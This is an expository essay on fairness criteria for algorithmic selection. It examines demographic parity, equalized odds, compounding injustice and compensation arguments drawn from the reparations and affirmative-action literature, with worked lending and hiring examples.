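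But the therapy case also differs from most selection in that nobody competes for the treatment, and an accurate decision gives everyone what is best for them. In a competition for jobs, the rejected applicants usually wanted the job and lose something when others get it. The case therefore refutes the rule as a general principle, but a narrower rule could still hold for scarce goods that all applicants have reason to want.

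More cautiously, Hertweck and Heitz suggest that demographic parity might make sense if unjust circumstances caused the differences and if enforcing it at least does not harm the group that is already worse off. This rules out leaving ten green children untreated but does not clearly rule out giving ten healthy orange children migraines, which would be just as pointless.

### The rescue drones

The second case is meant to show that demographic parity can be called for even without equal potential, measurement bias or developmental injustice. After a flood, a program decides where to send rescue drones. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs. A drone is more likely to save someone where more people live, so a program that maximizes lives saved sends most drones to the city. An orange person is then perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green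 person.

Hertweck and colleagues suppose that both groups have a slight inborn preference for neighbours from their own group, which can gradually separate them without any injustice. They also drop the assumption of equal potential, since people may be born with different dispositions to live in cities. They still conclude that fairness calls for equal chances of rescue across the groups, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to die for living in a suburb. They accept that a good program would balance this against the number of lives saved.

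They concede that this example is less robust than the first. Some people will think that saving the most lives is the right policy. Even if equal need gives everyone a claim to an equal chance, that claim belongs to individuals, so an orange person in the suburbs has the same complaint as a green neighbour. Suppose 900 orange and 100 green people live in the city, with the numbers reversed in the suburbs. A rescue service could satisfy demographic parity by saving 100 people from each group, all of them in the city, and no one in the suburbs. Unequal rescue rates between the groups are evidence here of unfairness to suburban residents, but equalizing the rates need not remove it.

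### Disparities a decision must not enlarge

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, start from the more modest requirement that decisions not amplify disparities. A decision amplifies a disparity if the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in the quality that really matters. They say an assumption supports a criterion if every predictor that meets the criterion avoids amplification and the criterion still permits a perfect predictor. The table gives their results when exactly one of Friedler's assumptions is true.

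| Criterion | The groups are really equal | The records are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Supported | Prevents amplification but rules out a perfect predictor |
| Equalized odds | Can allow amplification | Supported |

For yes-or-no decisions, McNamara's formula implies the result for equalized odds with accurate records, because T − F cannot be more than 1. With biased records, a decision that satisfies equalized odds can enlarge the real gap. In the lending case, the recorded gap is 30 points, but the real gap in paying on time is 15. Suppose a predictor satisfies equalized odds, with true and false positive rates of 80 and 20 per cent for both groups, measured against the records. It approves 56 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, an 18-point gap that is larger than the real one. With rates of 60 and 40 per cent, the gap would be only 6 points, so in this case the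 better predictor of the biased records amplifies the disparity.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is ever exactly true, so they add a range of cases between them. Let α be the share of the recorded gap that is real. Their test is then:

gap in selection rates ≤ α × gap in recorded base rates

If α is 0, the test is the same as demographic parity. If α is 1, every decision that satisfies equalized odds passes. In the lending case α is one half, so the gap may be up to 15 points. Setting α too low rules out perfect decisions, while setting it too high may allow amplification. Under demographic parity, the bank's average accuracy for men and women could not exceed 92.5 per cent. The bank could reach this figure by approving the 450 men who pay on time and 450 women, including the 300 who pay on time.

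Binns agrees that demographic parity is suitable when differences in qualification are unjust, but he associates the assumption that they are not unjust with equal calibration. He associates equal error rates with the view that injustice has shaped the records. Yeom and Tschantz reply that calibration cannot prevent disparities from being amplified once a selector applies a cut-off. Suppose half of each group is qualified. A program gives everyone in group A a score of 50 per cent, about 980 of 1,000 people in group B a score of 51 per cent, and the rest of group B a score of zero. The scores are calibrated, but a cut-off of 50.5 per cent selects almost all of group B and nobody from group A.

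These theorems do not settle whether a selector should correct for developmental injustice, because they leave open which quality should matter. Half of the recorded gap is real if the bank should judge women by how they actually pay, but none of it is if the bank should judge them by how they would pay in equal circumstances. In the second case, demographic parity is the criterion the theorems support. Yeom and Tschantz also allow that amplifying a disparity may be fair when it benefits an oppressed group and helps to correct a historical wrong.

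### Compounding an injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that banks and employers may have a reason to respond to circumstances they did not cause, such as a customer's single parenthood or the underfunding of local schools. She distinguishes three kinds of duty that past injustice can create: to build fairer institutions for the future, to compensate victims for what they have lost, and to treat victims differently when dealing with them now. Her argument concerns the last of these.

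Hellman gives the example of Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Women who have suffered abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices charges Amy more. The insurer did not hurt her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price and so adds a financial loss to her injuries. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice. Someone compounds an injustice when they base a decision on it, or on its immediate effects, and the decision makes the harm worse.

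The employer's link to the injustice is less direct. Aliyah went to a bad school because the state distributed money unjustly, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills for the job. Hellman thinks the employer bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, though less than the state. The employer chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them, knowing that schools are unequal.

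Hellman's principle applies to measurement bias as well as to developmental injustice. Better data will help if prejudiced managers underrate women. But if women really have less money because employers underpaid them, accurate data will still perpetuate the injustice, and a more accurate predictor may do so more efficiently. Looking for other predictors may not help much. In another of Hellman's examples, racial discrimination has kept Darnell's salary low. A lender replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status, but low pay and discrimination may have affected all of these.

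Other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary price and spread the cost over all its customers. A competitor could then undercut it, so a law may have to require every insurer to do the same, and many American states have passed such laws. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. A selector can rarely be sure that injustice caused a particular difference, so she thinks it should act on the best evidence and give the principle less weight when that evidence is weak.

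Hellman's reason concerns people whom an injustice has harmed, and a bank could act on it without equalizing selection rates, as demographic parity requires. A man whose school was as bad as Aliyah's has the same claim as she does. A member of a disadvantaged group who escaped the injustice may have no such claim, but could still be selected if rates were equalized. Demographic parity is at best a rough way to follow the principle when a selector knows that injustice has affected a group but cannot tell which members it has harmed.

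Hellman also leaves open whether people have a reason not to compound mere misfortune. Suppose Brett's father and brother are in prison, and data show that people from such families reoffend more often. If it seems wrong for a parole board to count this against him, the reason may have little to do with injustice. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that at least some of the principle's appeal comes from a different duty that is easy to confuse with it.

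### Better predictions for disadvantaged groups

Past injustice can also be a reason to reduce errors. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone use it to defend their principle that a model should not be needlessly less accurate for disadvantaged groups. They argue that data and instruments are often designed with advantaged people as the norm. For example, exam-monitoring software may work worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Improving such software helps remedy past injustice and avoids helping to sustain it.

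Lazar and Stone thus give a partly remedial reason for something close to equalized odds, which people more often defend as equality of opportunity. But their principle is more flexible than equalized odds. A lender need not make its predictions for group A worse merely to match those for group B. A gap is less serious if it is an innocent statistical effect, as in Hedden's coin example, and more serious if the model learned from an unjust past or if a powerful organisation chooses to rely on it.

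The principle concerns how well a model predicts, so it cannot deal with developmental injustice on its own. A program that perfectly predicted who would pay on time would satisfy it, even though it approved 450 men and only 300 women. Lazar and Stone leave such outcomes to separate principles for decisions. They worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society would bypass democratic debate.

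### Evidence that depends on injustice

Hellman's principle covers a very wide range of decisions. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts crime from past records, while the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to detect crimes as they happen. Segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more police there and expose more innocent residents to mistaken stops. On Hellman's account, both compound the injustice, but the predictive system seems less fair than the cameras. It would still seem less fair if the two systems had equal false positive rates.

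Loi and colleagues explain the difference with a test that has three steps:

1. Identify what makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar society without the injustice and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.

Camera footage passes the test because a camera would record a crime in a just society too. Past crime records fail if segregation and neglect explain why crime returns to the same places, but records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass because crowds would attract thieves even in a just society. When evidence fails, Loi and colleagues advise more caution in using it to punish or restrict people, but see the failure as an additional reason to use it to help them, for example by improving street lighting.

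In cases of developmental injustice, the test and Hellman's principle can give different answers. Aliyah's lack of skills would also predict poor performance in a just society, so this evidence passes the test, although fewer people like her would lack the skills there. Similarly, in a medical example, poverty may cause diabetes, but if diabetes makes a drug less effective, it would do so in any society. Unstable housing, by contrast, predicts poor results because patients miss appointments or cannot store their medicine. Loi and colleagues recommend helping these patients with transport or housing instead of denying them treatment.

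By the same reasoning, a bank should ask why single parents pay late. The evidence fails the test if unequal pay and a lack of affordable childcare explain the late payments, and passes if any household with one income would have the same difficulty. In the first case, more flexible payment dates might help borrowers more than a loan on the usual terms. To tell which case applies, the bank has to make a judgement about a society that nobody has observed. Loi and colleagues accept this uncertainty and ask only for reasonable confidence based on what is known about causes. Whether refusing a loan counts as punitive is also unclear, because the bank is protecting its money but the refusal still leaves the applicant worse off.

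### Refusing to pass on an injustice

An insurer's reason to charge Amy the ordinary price arises because she has applied for a policy, and it concerns only the harm that the insurer's own decision would add. Charging that price does not compensate her for the abuse, and her abuser still owes her whatever he owed before. By contrast, employers who rejected Darnell because of his race owe him compensation even if they never deal with him again.

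The loss from past discrimination can be very different in size from the loss a lender would add by compounding it. Suppose discrimination has cost Darnell $40,000 in wages, and being refused a loan would cost him another $5,000. A lender that avoids compounding the injustice spares him the $5,000 loss, but he is still missing the $40,000. Compensating him for the lost wages would require $40,000, or some other benefit worth that much, from someone who owes it to him.

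The same applies to the 150 additional women who would get loans if the bank approved 450 instead of 300. The bank would no longer hold their circumstances against them, but they would have to repay the loans with interest. To count the loans as compensation, one would have to show that the bank owes these women something and that the loans are worth about as much as what they lost.

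## The compensation argument for demographic parity

Philosophers have long debated what people and institutions owe for past wrongs, in discussions of reparations for slavery and of hiring preferences for women and black applicants.

### What a claim to compensation needs

The simplest case of compensation is theft. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, describes the philosopher Bernard Boxill's example in which Dick steals Harry's bicycle and has to give it back. Dick did the wrong, Harry suffered it, and Dick can repair it. If Dick has wrecked the bicycle, he owes Harry something of equal value. If Harry also lost a day's pay because he could not get to work, Dick owes him that too.

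A full claim to compensation has five parts, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* discusses through the work of John Locke and Robert Nozick:

- A wrong. Insurance may cover a loss that is nobody's fault, but that is a different kind of claim. The encyclopedia uses the word "reparations" when a wrong caused the loss.
- A victim whom the wrong harmed. She need not be its direct target. If a man's murder leaves his daughter in poverty, she may have a claim against the murderer.
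- Someone who is liable. Locke held that a victim can ask anyone for help but can demand reparation only from the wrongdoer, who owes it even if he gained nothing from the wrong.
- A loss, measured against how the victim would otherwise have fared. In Nozick's definition, full compensation makes a person "no worse off than he would otherwise have been".
- A fitting remedy. Depending on the harm, this might be land, money, a job or an apology.

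Compensation measures a loss by comparing the victim's life with the life she would have had without the wrong, whereas equality compares her life with other people's. A rich man has a claim against a thief who robs him, even if he is still richer than most people. Compensation can therefore leave people worse off than others, equal to them or better off. Demographic parity compares one group with another, so a compensation argument for it has to show that the two comparisons give the same result.

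### The debate on preferential hiring

In 1972, new American rules required universities with government contracts to set goals and timetables for hiring women and minorities. According to Robert Fullinwider's *Affirmative Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophical debate about preference began in the journal *Analysis* and grew rapidly after two essays appeared elsewhere in 1973.

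Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preference in hiring as redress for the past exclusion of women and African-Americans from universities and workplaces. She limited her main argument to equally qualified candidates, though she thought it might extend to others. Demographic parity can require an employer to prefer less qualified candidates, which her main argument does not defend. Suppose an employer has 500 jobs and can only sort applicants into strong and weak. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 in A and 200 in B are strong. A lottery among the strong applicants would give about 375 jobs to group A and 125 to group B. If the employer instead prefers group B whenever two candidates are equally strong, it hires all 200 of group B's strong applicants and 300 from group A. Demographic parity requires 250 from each, so the employer would have to hire 50 weak applicants from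 group B ahead of strong ones from group A.

Thomas Nagel reached a weaker conclusion in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*. He thought that justice does not require preferential policies, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust. Someone who agrees with him can accept that an employer may equalize selection rates, but cannot say that the employer owes this to anyone.

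Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman objected that preference as redress tends to benefit the group members whom past wrongs harmed least, and that it burdens young applicants who are unlikely to have wronged anyone. Critics also argued that preference violates rights, such as the right to equal consideration or the most competent applicant's right to the job.

Goldman based the right of the most competent on a rule that he thought rational people would choose if they were all equally placed. But he allowed temporary preference where opportunities are very unequal, if it would make later competition fairer. This exception depends on future benefits, so it does not make preference a form of compensation.

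### Whether the right people benefit

Some cases of preference meet all five conditions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* describes a firm that turned down the best candidate for a well-paid job because she was black. If the job becomes vacant again, the firm could plausibly compensate her by hiring her ahead of better-qualified candidates. The fiercest critics of affirmative action usually claimed they would support preference of this kind. They objected that most of its actual beneficiaries were young, well qualified and looking for their first job.

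This problem is hard to avoid because employers select among applicants. An employer that hires more people from a disadvantaged group will usually take the group's strongest applicants, who have often suffered less than people who left school early. The people most harmed by the injustice may not apply at all.

Defenders can answer that a smaller harm still gives someone a claim to compensation. If a careless driver dents one car and wrecks another, the owner of the dented car has a claim too. This explains why a well-qualified applicant might be entitled to something, but not why she should get a job while people with larger claims get nothing.

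Another reply is that discrimination that held back an applicant's parents and grandparents probably harmed her too, even if no employer has ever rejected her. Critics responded that the older relatives would have to prove in court that they had suffered discrimination, which was usually almost impossible.

The best answer is that group membership can serve as evidence of harm when better evidence is unavailable or too expensive. Carl Cohen, in *Why Race Preference Is Wrong and Bad*, objects that people deserve compensation for an injury, not for the colour of their skin. But one can accept this and still use race to decide who gets help because, as James Nickel argued in 1974, the injury justifies the programme and race is only an administrative sign of who has suffered it. Mary Anne Warren argued similarly that a woman who benefits from preference based on sex has very likely suffered from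 sexism or will do so, and that a man who loses out has very likely gained from it or will.

Compensating a whole group works better when the harm is spread evenly among its members. If nearly all of them have claims of similar size, a rule that covers everybody makes few mistakes, and preventing those mistakes might not justify holding separate hearings. If a third of the members suffered badly and the rest hardly at all, most of the benefit may go to people with little or no claim. Sher argued that preference meant to offset unfair disadvantages has to vary with people's backgrounds, and that giving it to every black or female applicant is too crude.

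Demographic parity is even cruder, because it constrains only each group's selection rate. A lender can satisfy it by approving the best-off members of group B instead of those with the strongest claims to compensation.

### Who bears the cost

When the number of places is fixed, each extra place for one group means one fewer for everyone else. Thomson accepted that few of the young white men who would lose jobs had wronged anyone. But she thought they had benefited from wrongs done by the community, so it was not entirely inappropriate for them to bear the loss.

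In 1975, Fullinwider challenged the claim that someone who profits from a wrong owes compensation to its victim. Suppose my neighbour pays a firm to repave his driveway, but an enemy of his switches the instructions and the workers pave mine instead. I have gained from a wrong done to my neighbour. Fullinwider thought it would be decent of me to pay him, but that I do not owe him the money, because I did nothing wrong and never asked for the work.

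James Rachels argued that some white applicants have better credentials only because they did not face the obstacles their black competitors faced. On this view, a rejected white applicant may lose only an advantage he should never have had. Rachels admitted that preferring black applicants would still be unjust to some white applicants, but thought that without this preference many black applicants would suffer injustice.

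Locke's discussion of war supports a more precise version of this reply. He held that the victor in a just war may take reparations from the estates of those who fought unjustly, as long as something is left for their innocent wives and children. The children inherit less because part of the estate was never their father's to leave them, not because they are being punished for his crime. Similarly, an applicant from group A has no claim to a place that he would not have won if group B had been treated justly. This reply does not justify denying him a place that he would have won anyway.

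In lending, unlike hiring, a bank can often approve more people in group B without rejecting anybody in group A, and then its owners bear the cost. That is appropriate if the bank itself discriminated, but a bank founded ten years ago did not discriminate in the 1950s. In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), Binns asks more generally whether an institution's past injustices can support claims against it today. Such claims are easiest to support when the same institution still exists, since a company, university or government can outlive everyone who took part in the wrong.

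A government that permitted discrimination for decades may therefore be liable even when the bank is not. It could provide compensation through the bank, for example by guaranteeing additional loans, with taxpayers covering the defaults. Many taxpayers are also innocent of the discrimination, but each would pay only a small amount, whereas a rejected applicant may lose a career.

### Claims of groups

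Mismatches between victims and beneficiaries would matter less if the claim to compensation belonged to the group. Paul Taylor argued in 1973 that when a social practice has singled people out for a shared characteristic, society as a whole owes compensation to the group that shares it. Aloka Wijesundara, in *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action*, likewise defends a group-based response, arguing that discrimination harms people because they belong to a group.

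This view fits demographic parity better than individual claims do, because both the loss and the selection rate would belong to the group. The objection that a particular new employee had suffered little would no longer be decisive. Similarly, a club can use a payment for its burnt-down hall to build one for new members.

The comparison with a club also shows where the view is weak. A club can own property, decide what compensation to accept and share the benefit among its members. So can American Indian nations, many of which are demanding the return of their land. Women as a group cannot, and neither can all the borrowers of one race. If a lender approves 120 more people in group B, the members it still rejects get nothing unless those loans somehow help them too. A fund or a school open to every member would be a better way to compensate the whole group.

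An employer that rejects all women wrongs each woman who applies, and each has her own claim, so the way discrimination works does not show that the group itself is the victim either. The women's claims rest on the same reason, which is a good argument for a programme that deals with them together. This is again Nickel's point about administration.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Compensation requires a comparison with how the victim would have fared without the wrong. But large injustices affect who meets whom and who has children. Without slavery, today's black Americans would never have been born, so it seems that slavery cannot have made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In the special issue that *Legacies of Historical Injustice* introduces, David Heyd argues that appealing to groups instead of individuals does not avoid the problem.

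The *Black Reparations* entry gives a reply that relies on later wrongs. Tom and Beulah are freed from slavery, but the government prevents them from exercising their rights and never compensates them. They later have a daughter, Eulah, and the government continues to wrong them in both ways. Because her parents are still poor and uneducated, Eulah grows up poor and uneducated. If the government had begun to treat her parents justly the day after her conception, she would still have existed and would have had a better life. Her claim is for this harm to her, so it may be larger or smaller than what the government owed her parents.

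The reply depends on treating a failure to pay compensation as a new wrong. Boxill and Sher both argue for this, and Andrew Cohen (2009) develops their argument in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*. The idea is plausible in ordinary cases. If you wrongly break my arm and then refuse to pay for treatment, and I spend an extra month in pain as a result, you owe me for that month as well as for the injury.

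Another argument avoids the problem by appealing to inheritance. The freed slaves had a right to compensation, nobody paid it, and their descendants inherited the right like other property. This argument does not have to show that slavery harmed anyone alive today. Stephen Kershnar objects in *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* that the existence and size of such claims are doubtful, that some sums might have to be subtracted, and that it is hard to identify anyone who still owes the money. An inherited claim also fits selection poorly, because each heir's share of an estate depends on how many heirs there are, not on how many of them apply for a mortgage.

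Eulah's kind of claim is therefore more useful for lending and hiring. Many of the wrongs that affect today's applicants, such as underfunded schools or discrimination against their parents at work, happened during the applicants' lifetimes. But her kind of claim requires a different comparison. An auditor has to ask how group B's applicants would have fared if, from their conception on, others had treated them and their parents justly, including by paying what they already owed. The claim doesn't cover any part of the gap that would still remain.

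### From a loss to a selection rate

The compensation argument leads to demographic parity only if the groups would have had equal base rates without the injustice, the selector owes compensation for the whole difference, and selection is an appropriate way to provide it.

The lender's example shows what happens when the first condition fails. The base rates are 60 and 30 per cent, and the lender, with true and false positive rates of 80 and 20 per cent, approves 56 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B. Suppose that injustice explains 20 of the 30 points between the base rates. Without it, 50 per cent of group B would have been qualified, and the same lender would have approved:

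0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

The injustice therefore lowered group B's approval rate by 12 percentage points, or 120 loans per 1,000 applicants. Demographic parity would raise the rate to 56 per cent, an increase of 18 points, which is 1.5 times the loss.

In general, if T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and u the part of the base-rate gap that injustice explains, then:

loss in selection rate = (T − F) × u

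Parity raises the rate by (T − F) times the whole gap. For any lender that does better than chance, the two amounts match only if injustice explains the entire gap. The table shows other cases.

| Points of base-rate gap due to injustice | Group B's base rate without it | Group B's selection rate without it | Loss | Increase under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 38% | 0 points | 18 points |
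| 10 | 40% | 44% | 6 points | 18 points |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 12 points | 18 points |
| 30 | 60% | 56% | 18 points | 18 points |
| 40 | 70% | 62% | 24 points | 18 points |

In the last row, group B would have been better qualified than group A if nobody had wronged it, so parity gives group B too little. Someone who demands compensation therefore cannot be content with equal rates, though an egalitarian might be.

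The calculation assumes that the injustice did not affect group A's base rate, and that without it the lender would have been equally accurate and the same number of people would have applied. The last assumption can matter a lot. If 1,200 members of group B would have applied without the injustice, instead of 1,000, the lender would have approved 600. Parity gives the group only 560 loans, even though its approval rate is higher than the 50 per cent it would have had.

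A fixed number of loans also changes the result. Suppose the lender can make only 940. Without the injustice, it would have wanted to approve 560 people in group A and 500 in group B, a total of 1,060, which is 120 too many. If it had cut both numbers by the same proportion, group A would have had 497 loans and group B 443. They now have 560 and 380, so the injustice has moved 63 loans from group B to group A. Parity would move 90 from group A to group B. By the reasoning from Locke's estates, group A's applicants cannot complain about losing the 63, but their group would have had the other 27 even without the injustice.

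#### What this selector owes

The second condition concerns liability. If the lender's own past conduct explains only 5 of the 20 points, and it is liable only for that, it owes group B an increase of 3 points, from 38 to 41 per cent. Schools, employers and governments may owe the rest, but demographic parity requires whoever makes the next selection to compensate for all of it. If every lender, employer and university equalized its rates for this reason, each would be compensating for the whole harm in its own field.

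Debts also accumulate and can be paid off. Suppose the lender caused the full 12-point loss and has received 1,000 applications a year from group B for ten years. It then owes the group 1,200 loans from the past. Each year parity gives the group 60 more loans than it would have had without the injustice, and a defender of parity could count these toward the debt, which would take 20 years to clear. But the loans would mostly go to new applicants rather than the people the lender failed. And after 20 years, continuing to require equal rates would need another justification.

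#### Whether selection is a fitting remedy

Without the injustice, 200 more of group B's 1,000 applicants would have been qualified. The lender already selects 40 of them by mistake. If it makes its 120 additional loans at random among the 620 group B applicants it had rejected, about 31 go to people whom the injustice kept from qualifying, about 12 to qualified people, and about 77 to people who would not have qualified even without the injustice. Some people in the last two categories may also have suffered from the injustice, but the calculation does not count their losses.

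The 31 would have repaid their loans in a just society, but by the lender's definition of "qualified" they will default in this one, and defaulting may leave them worse off. Money, debt relief or lower interest rates would suit their claim to compensation better than a loan. Demographic parity is a more fitting remedy when it gives people jobs they can learn to do, or university places that come with extra teaching.

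Govind Ramnarayan, in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), thinks demographic parity may come closer to fairness than other criteria where past mistreatment explains the difference in base rates. But he recommends finding out why the rates differ and building those reasons into the decision rules as far as possible, instead of imposing parity without knowing the cause.

### Estimating the loss

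Nobody can observe what group B's base rate would have been without past discrimination. The legal scholar Boris Bittker, who wrote a book in favour of black reparations, remarked that no science can model what the United States would have been like if black people had come as voluntary immigrants, or if an integrated society had followed emancipation. His working hypothesis was that laws and other official acts were the main source of racial discrimination.

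The dispute over what would have happened after 1865 shows how much depends on such assumptions. Fullinwider argued that if the government had vigorously protected black Americans' civil and voting rights, the effects of slavery would have largely faded by now. He compared the freed slaves with poor European immigrants, who arrived with little but their labour and gradually prospered. The *Black Reparations* entry replies that slavery had kept the freed slaves from developing skills that the immigrants had, and that private prejudice would still have excluded them from useful friendships, marriages and business contacts. If Fullinwider is right, later governments are responsible for almost the whole gap. If the entry is right, a gap would have remained even with equal protection of rights, and one also has to estimate what timely compensation would have achieved.

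Narrower questions are easier to study. Loi and colleagues cite a causal analysis of redlining, the practice of marking certain neighbourhoods, many of them black, as too risky for mortgages. It connects redlining with lower home ownership and property values. They also cite research that finds worse health in redlined areas, though this correlation does not show how much of the difference redlining caused. The lender needs to know how many more of today's applicants would repay a loan, and working that out from even a good estimate of lost property value would take several more steps.

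Victims' own choices may also affect what they are owed. Suppose two families lose the same amount through discrimination, and one recovers by working longer hours while the other gives up. David Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, asks whether responses like these should affect what a state owes. If they should, the world without the wrong is not the only relevant comparison with the present. Treating the actual gap as the loss might make the wrongdoer pay for choices it did not cause, and might also let it pay less when victims recover through their own efforts.

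Compensation is still owed when the size of the loss is uncertain, just as a court would not excuse a thief because the exact value of the stolen goods was unknown. But the uncertainty does affect the choice of rule. If injustice might explain from 10 to 30 of the 30 points, the loss is between 6 and 18 points, and parity corresponds to the top of that range. A selector that adopts parity in effect resolves all the doubt in group B's favour. That can be reasonable when the selector committed the injustice and destroyed the evidence, but it is harder to defend when innocent applicants bear the burden.

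### Remedies for documented victims

Compensation is easiest to justify when records show who suffered and how. In 1988, the US Congress authorized payments to Japanese American citizens whom the government had imprisoned during the Second World War. The government still existed, could identify its victims, and paid them money they could use as they liked.

A lender could do something similar on a small scale. If its files show that it refused 150 people from group B who met its standards at the time, it could offer them loans on the terms they should have had and pay them for what the refusal cost them. This would not require equal selection rates among new applicants, and no current applicant would lose a loan because of it. But the files would not include people who never applied because they expected a refusal, or people harmed by underfunded schools.

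*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) proposes that engineers estimate how much disadvantage a particular institution's discrimination has caused and adjust its decisions by that amount. If a university found that its preference for the children of former students had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points in its admissions score, that finding would support adding 20 points to their scores. Ho and Xiang developed the proposal as a reading of American law at the time, but its reasoning is compensatory, because the size of the adjustment depends on how much harm the institution has done.

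The adjustment can also depend on how the harm occurred. In another of Ho and Xiang's examples, a technology company predicts job performance partly from the number of optional computer science courses that applicants have taken. Minority students have taken fewer because they felt unwelcome, so the number is a poor measure of their ability. Lower cut-offs for all minority applicants would reduce the gap in hiring, but giving the courses less weight in their predictions would correct the particular error and help the able programmers who avoided the courses. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that the company may bear no responsibility for what happened at the universities.

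The main weakness of their approach is that responsibility is hard to trace, so, they say, many biased actions might go without a remedy. A government agency might train a hiring program on a technology company's records and so copy the company's bias, but the agency's responsibility would be hard to prove. A firm could also reorganize to escape its history, although labour law sometimes makes a new company liable for an old one's discrimination. Demographic parity avoids these problems only because it requires no proof of responsibility.

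### Reparative algorithms in housing and credit

Some researchers want to use algorithms directly for reparation. *Beyond Fairness* (Wonyoung So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) criticizes research on fair machine learning for examining single decisions as if the people in the data had always been treated fairly. It traces discrimination in American mortgage lending to a long series of public policies and private practices, including redlining, agreements that barred black families from buying certain houses, zoning rules that kept poorer people out, and predatory loans.

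In this setting, the groups' present base rates are part of what needs repair. Equal error rates would leave them unchanged. Equal approval rates might give black families more mortgages without replacing the wealth that earlier generations could not build.

Wonyoung So and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, model one remedy of this kind. American lenders can set up special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on special terms to people who would otherwise have difficulty getting it. So and D'Ignazio predict that nationwide programmes that select people by race would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as other existing forms. This modelled result suggests that a remedy loses much of its effect when it does not use the characteristic that the original discrimination was based on.

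Unlike demographic parity, such a programme can change the price and terms of credit as well as the number of approvals, and it can offer loans on those terms to a defined set of people without taking loans from anyone else. But like demographic parity, it relies on race as a sign of harm, so Sher's objection still applies. A programme could reduce the mismatch between race and harm by requiring evidence that an applicant's family had lived in a redlined area or that a lender had refused them, though this would exclude families who had lost their papers.

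*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) also builds on this work and argues for changing the structure of the decision. For tenants, a single missed payment can lead to an eviction case, which may harm their health, job prospects and chances of finding another home. More affordable housing would lower the risk for everyone, whatever rule landlords used to choose among applicants. This may help the victims of past injustice more than a higher selection rate would, but it also helps other tenants, so compensation cannot be its only justification.

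Aurora Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means, and the choice of target in these proposals depends on which meaning is used. So and D'Ignazio judge programmes by how far they close the gap in housing wealth between racial groups. Using this gap to measure compensation assumes that the groups would have been equally wealthy without the injustice, just as demographic parity assumes that they would have been equally qualified. If the aim is instead a society without racial gaps in wealth, the assumption is unnecessary, but the size of the remedy no longer depends on the size of the wrong.

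## Arguments for demographic parity that do not rest on compensation

A selector that owes nobody compensation may still have reason to equalize selection rates. One reason comes from equality of opportunity, the ideal people usually cite to support equalized odds.

### Effort as rank within a group

Luck egalitarians want people's prospects to depend on their choices, not their luck. This is hard to put into practice because luck also affects choices. A child whose parents left school early may leave early too, and nobody can say how much of that decision was the child's own.

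In *Equality of Opportunity: A Progress Report*, the economist John Roemer (2002) sorts people into types, each made up of people with the same circumstances, such as sex or parental education. He uses "effort" to mean whatever society holds people responsible for. Because the distribution of effort within a type is a characteristic of the type, no individual should be held responsible for it. Roemer therefore measures people's effort by their rank within their own type.

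Suppose effort in an advantaged type is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and in a disadvantaged type from 0.25 to 1.25. A person with an effort of 1.25 ranks at the top of the disadvantaged type but above only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer concludes that this person tried very hard if she belongs to the disadvantaged type, but not if she belongs to the advantaged one.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the idea with four job applicants. Sex is the circumstance and years of education represent effort.

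| Applicant | Years of education | Rank among applicants of the same sex |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st of 2 |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd of 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 1st of 2 |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd of 2 |

The Rawlsian version of the model compares years of education directly, so Alice and Bob, who have the same amount of schooling, must have the same prospects. The luck egalitarian version compares ranks, so Alice must have the same prospects as Ben, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice. Under this second version, an employer with two equally good jobs would give them to Alice and Ben.

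Demographic parity follows from this rule. Let π be the share of an applicant's own group that she outranks. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, however good or bad the group's records are. Roemer's rule requires that people with the same rank have the same chance of selection, q(π), whatever their group. A group's selection rate is the average of these chances:

selection rate = ∫₀¹ q(π) dπ

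The right-hand side does not depend on the group, so every group has the same selection rate. In the simplest case, the selector takes the top 30 per cent of each group.

A selector can satisfy demographic parity and still break Roemer's rule, for example by taking the top 30 per cent of group A and the bottom 30 per cent of group B. The argument therefore supports full equalization between groups only if the selector also follows the ranking within each group. In *How to Equalize Opportunities*, Roemer (2009) describes the goal as equality across types, with inequality remaining within each type.

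Because the rule leads to equal selection rates, it conflicts with equalized odds whenever base rates differ and the selector does better than chance.

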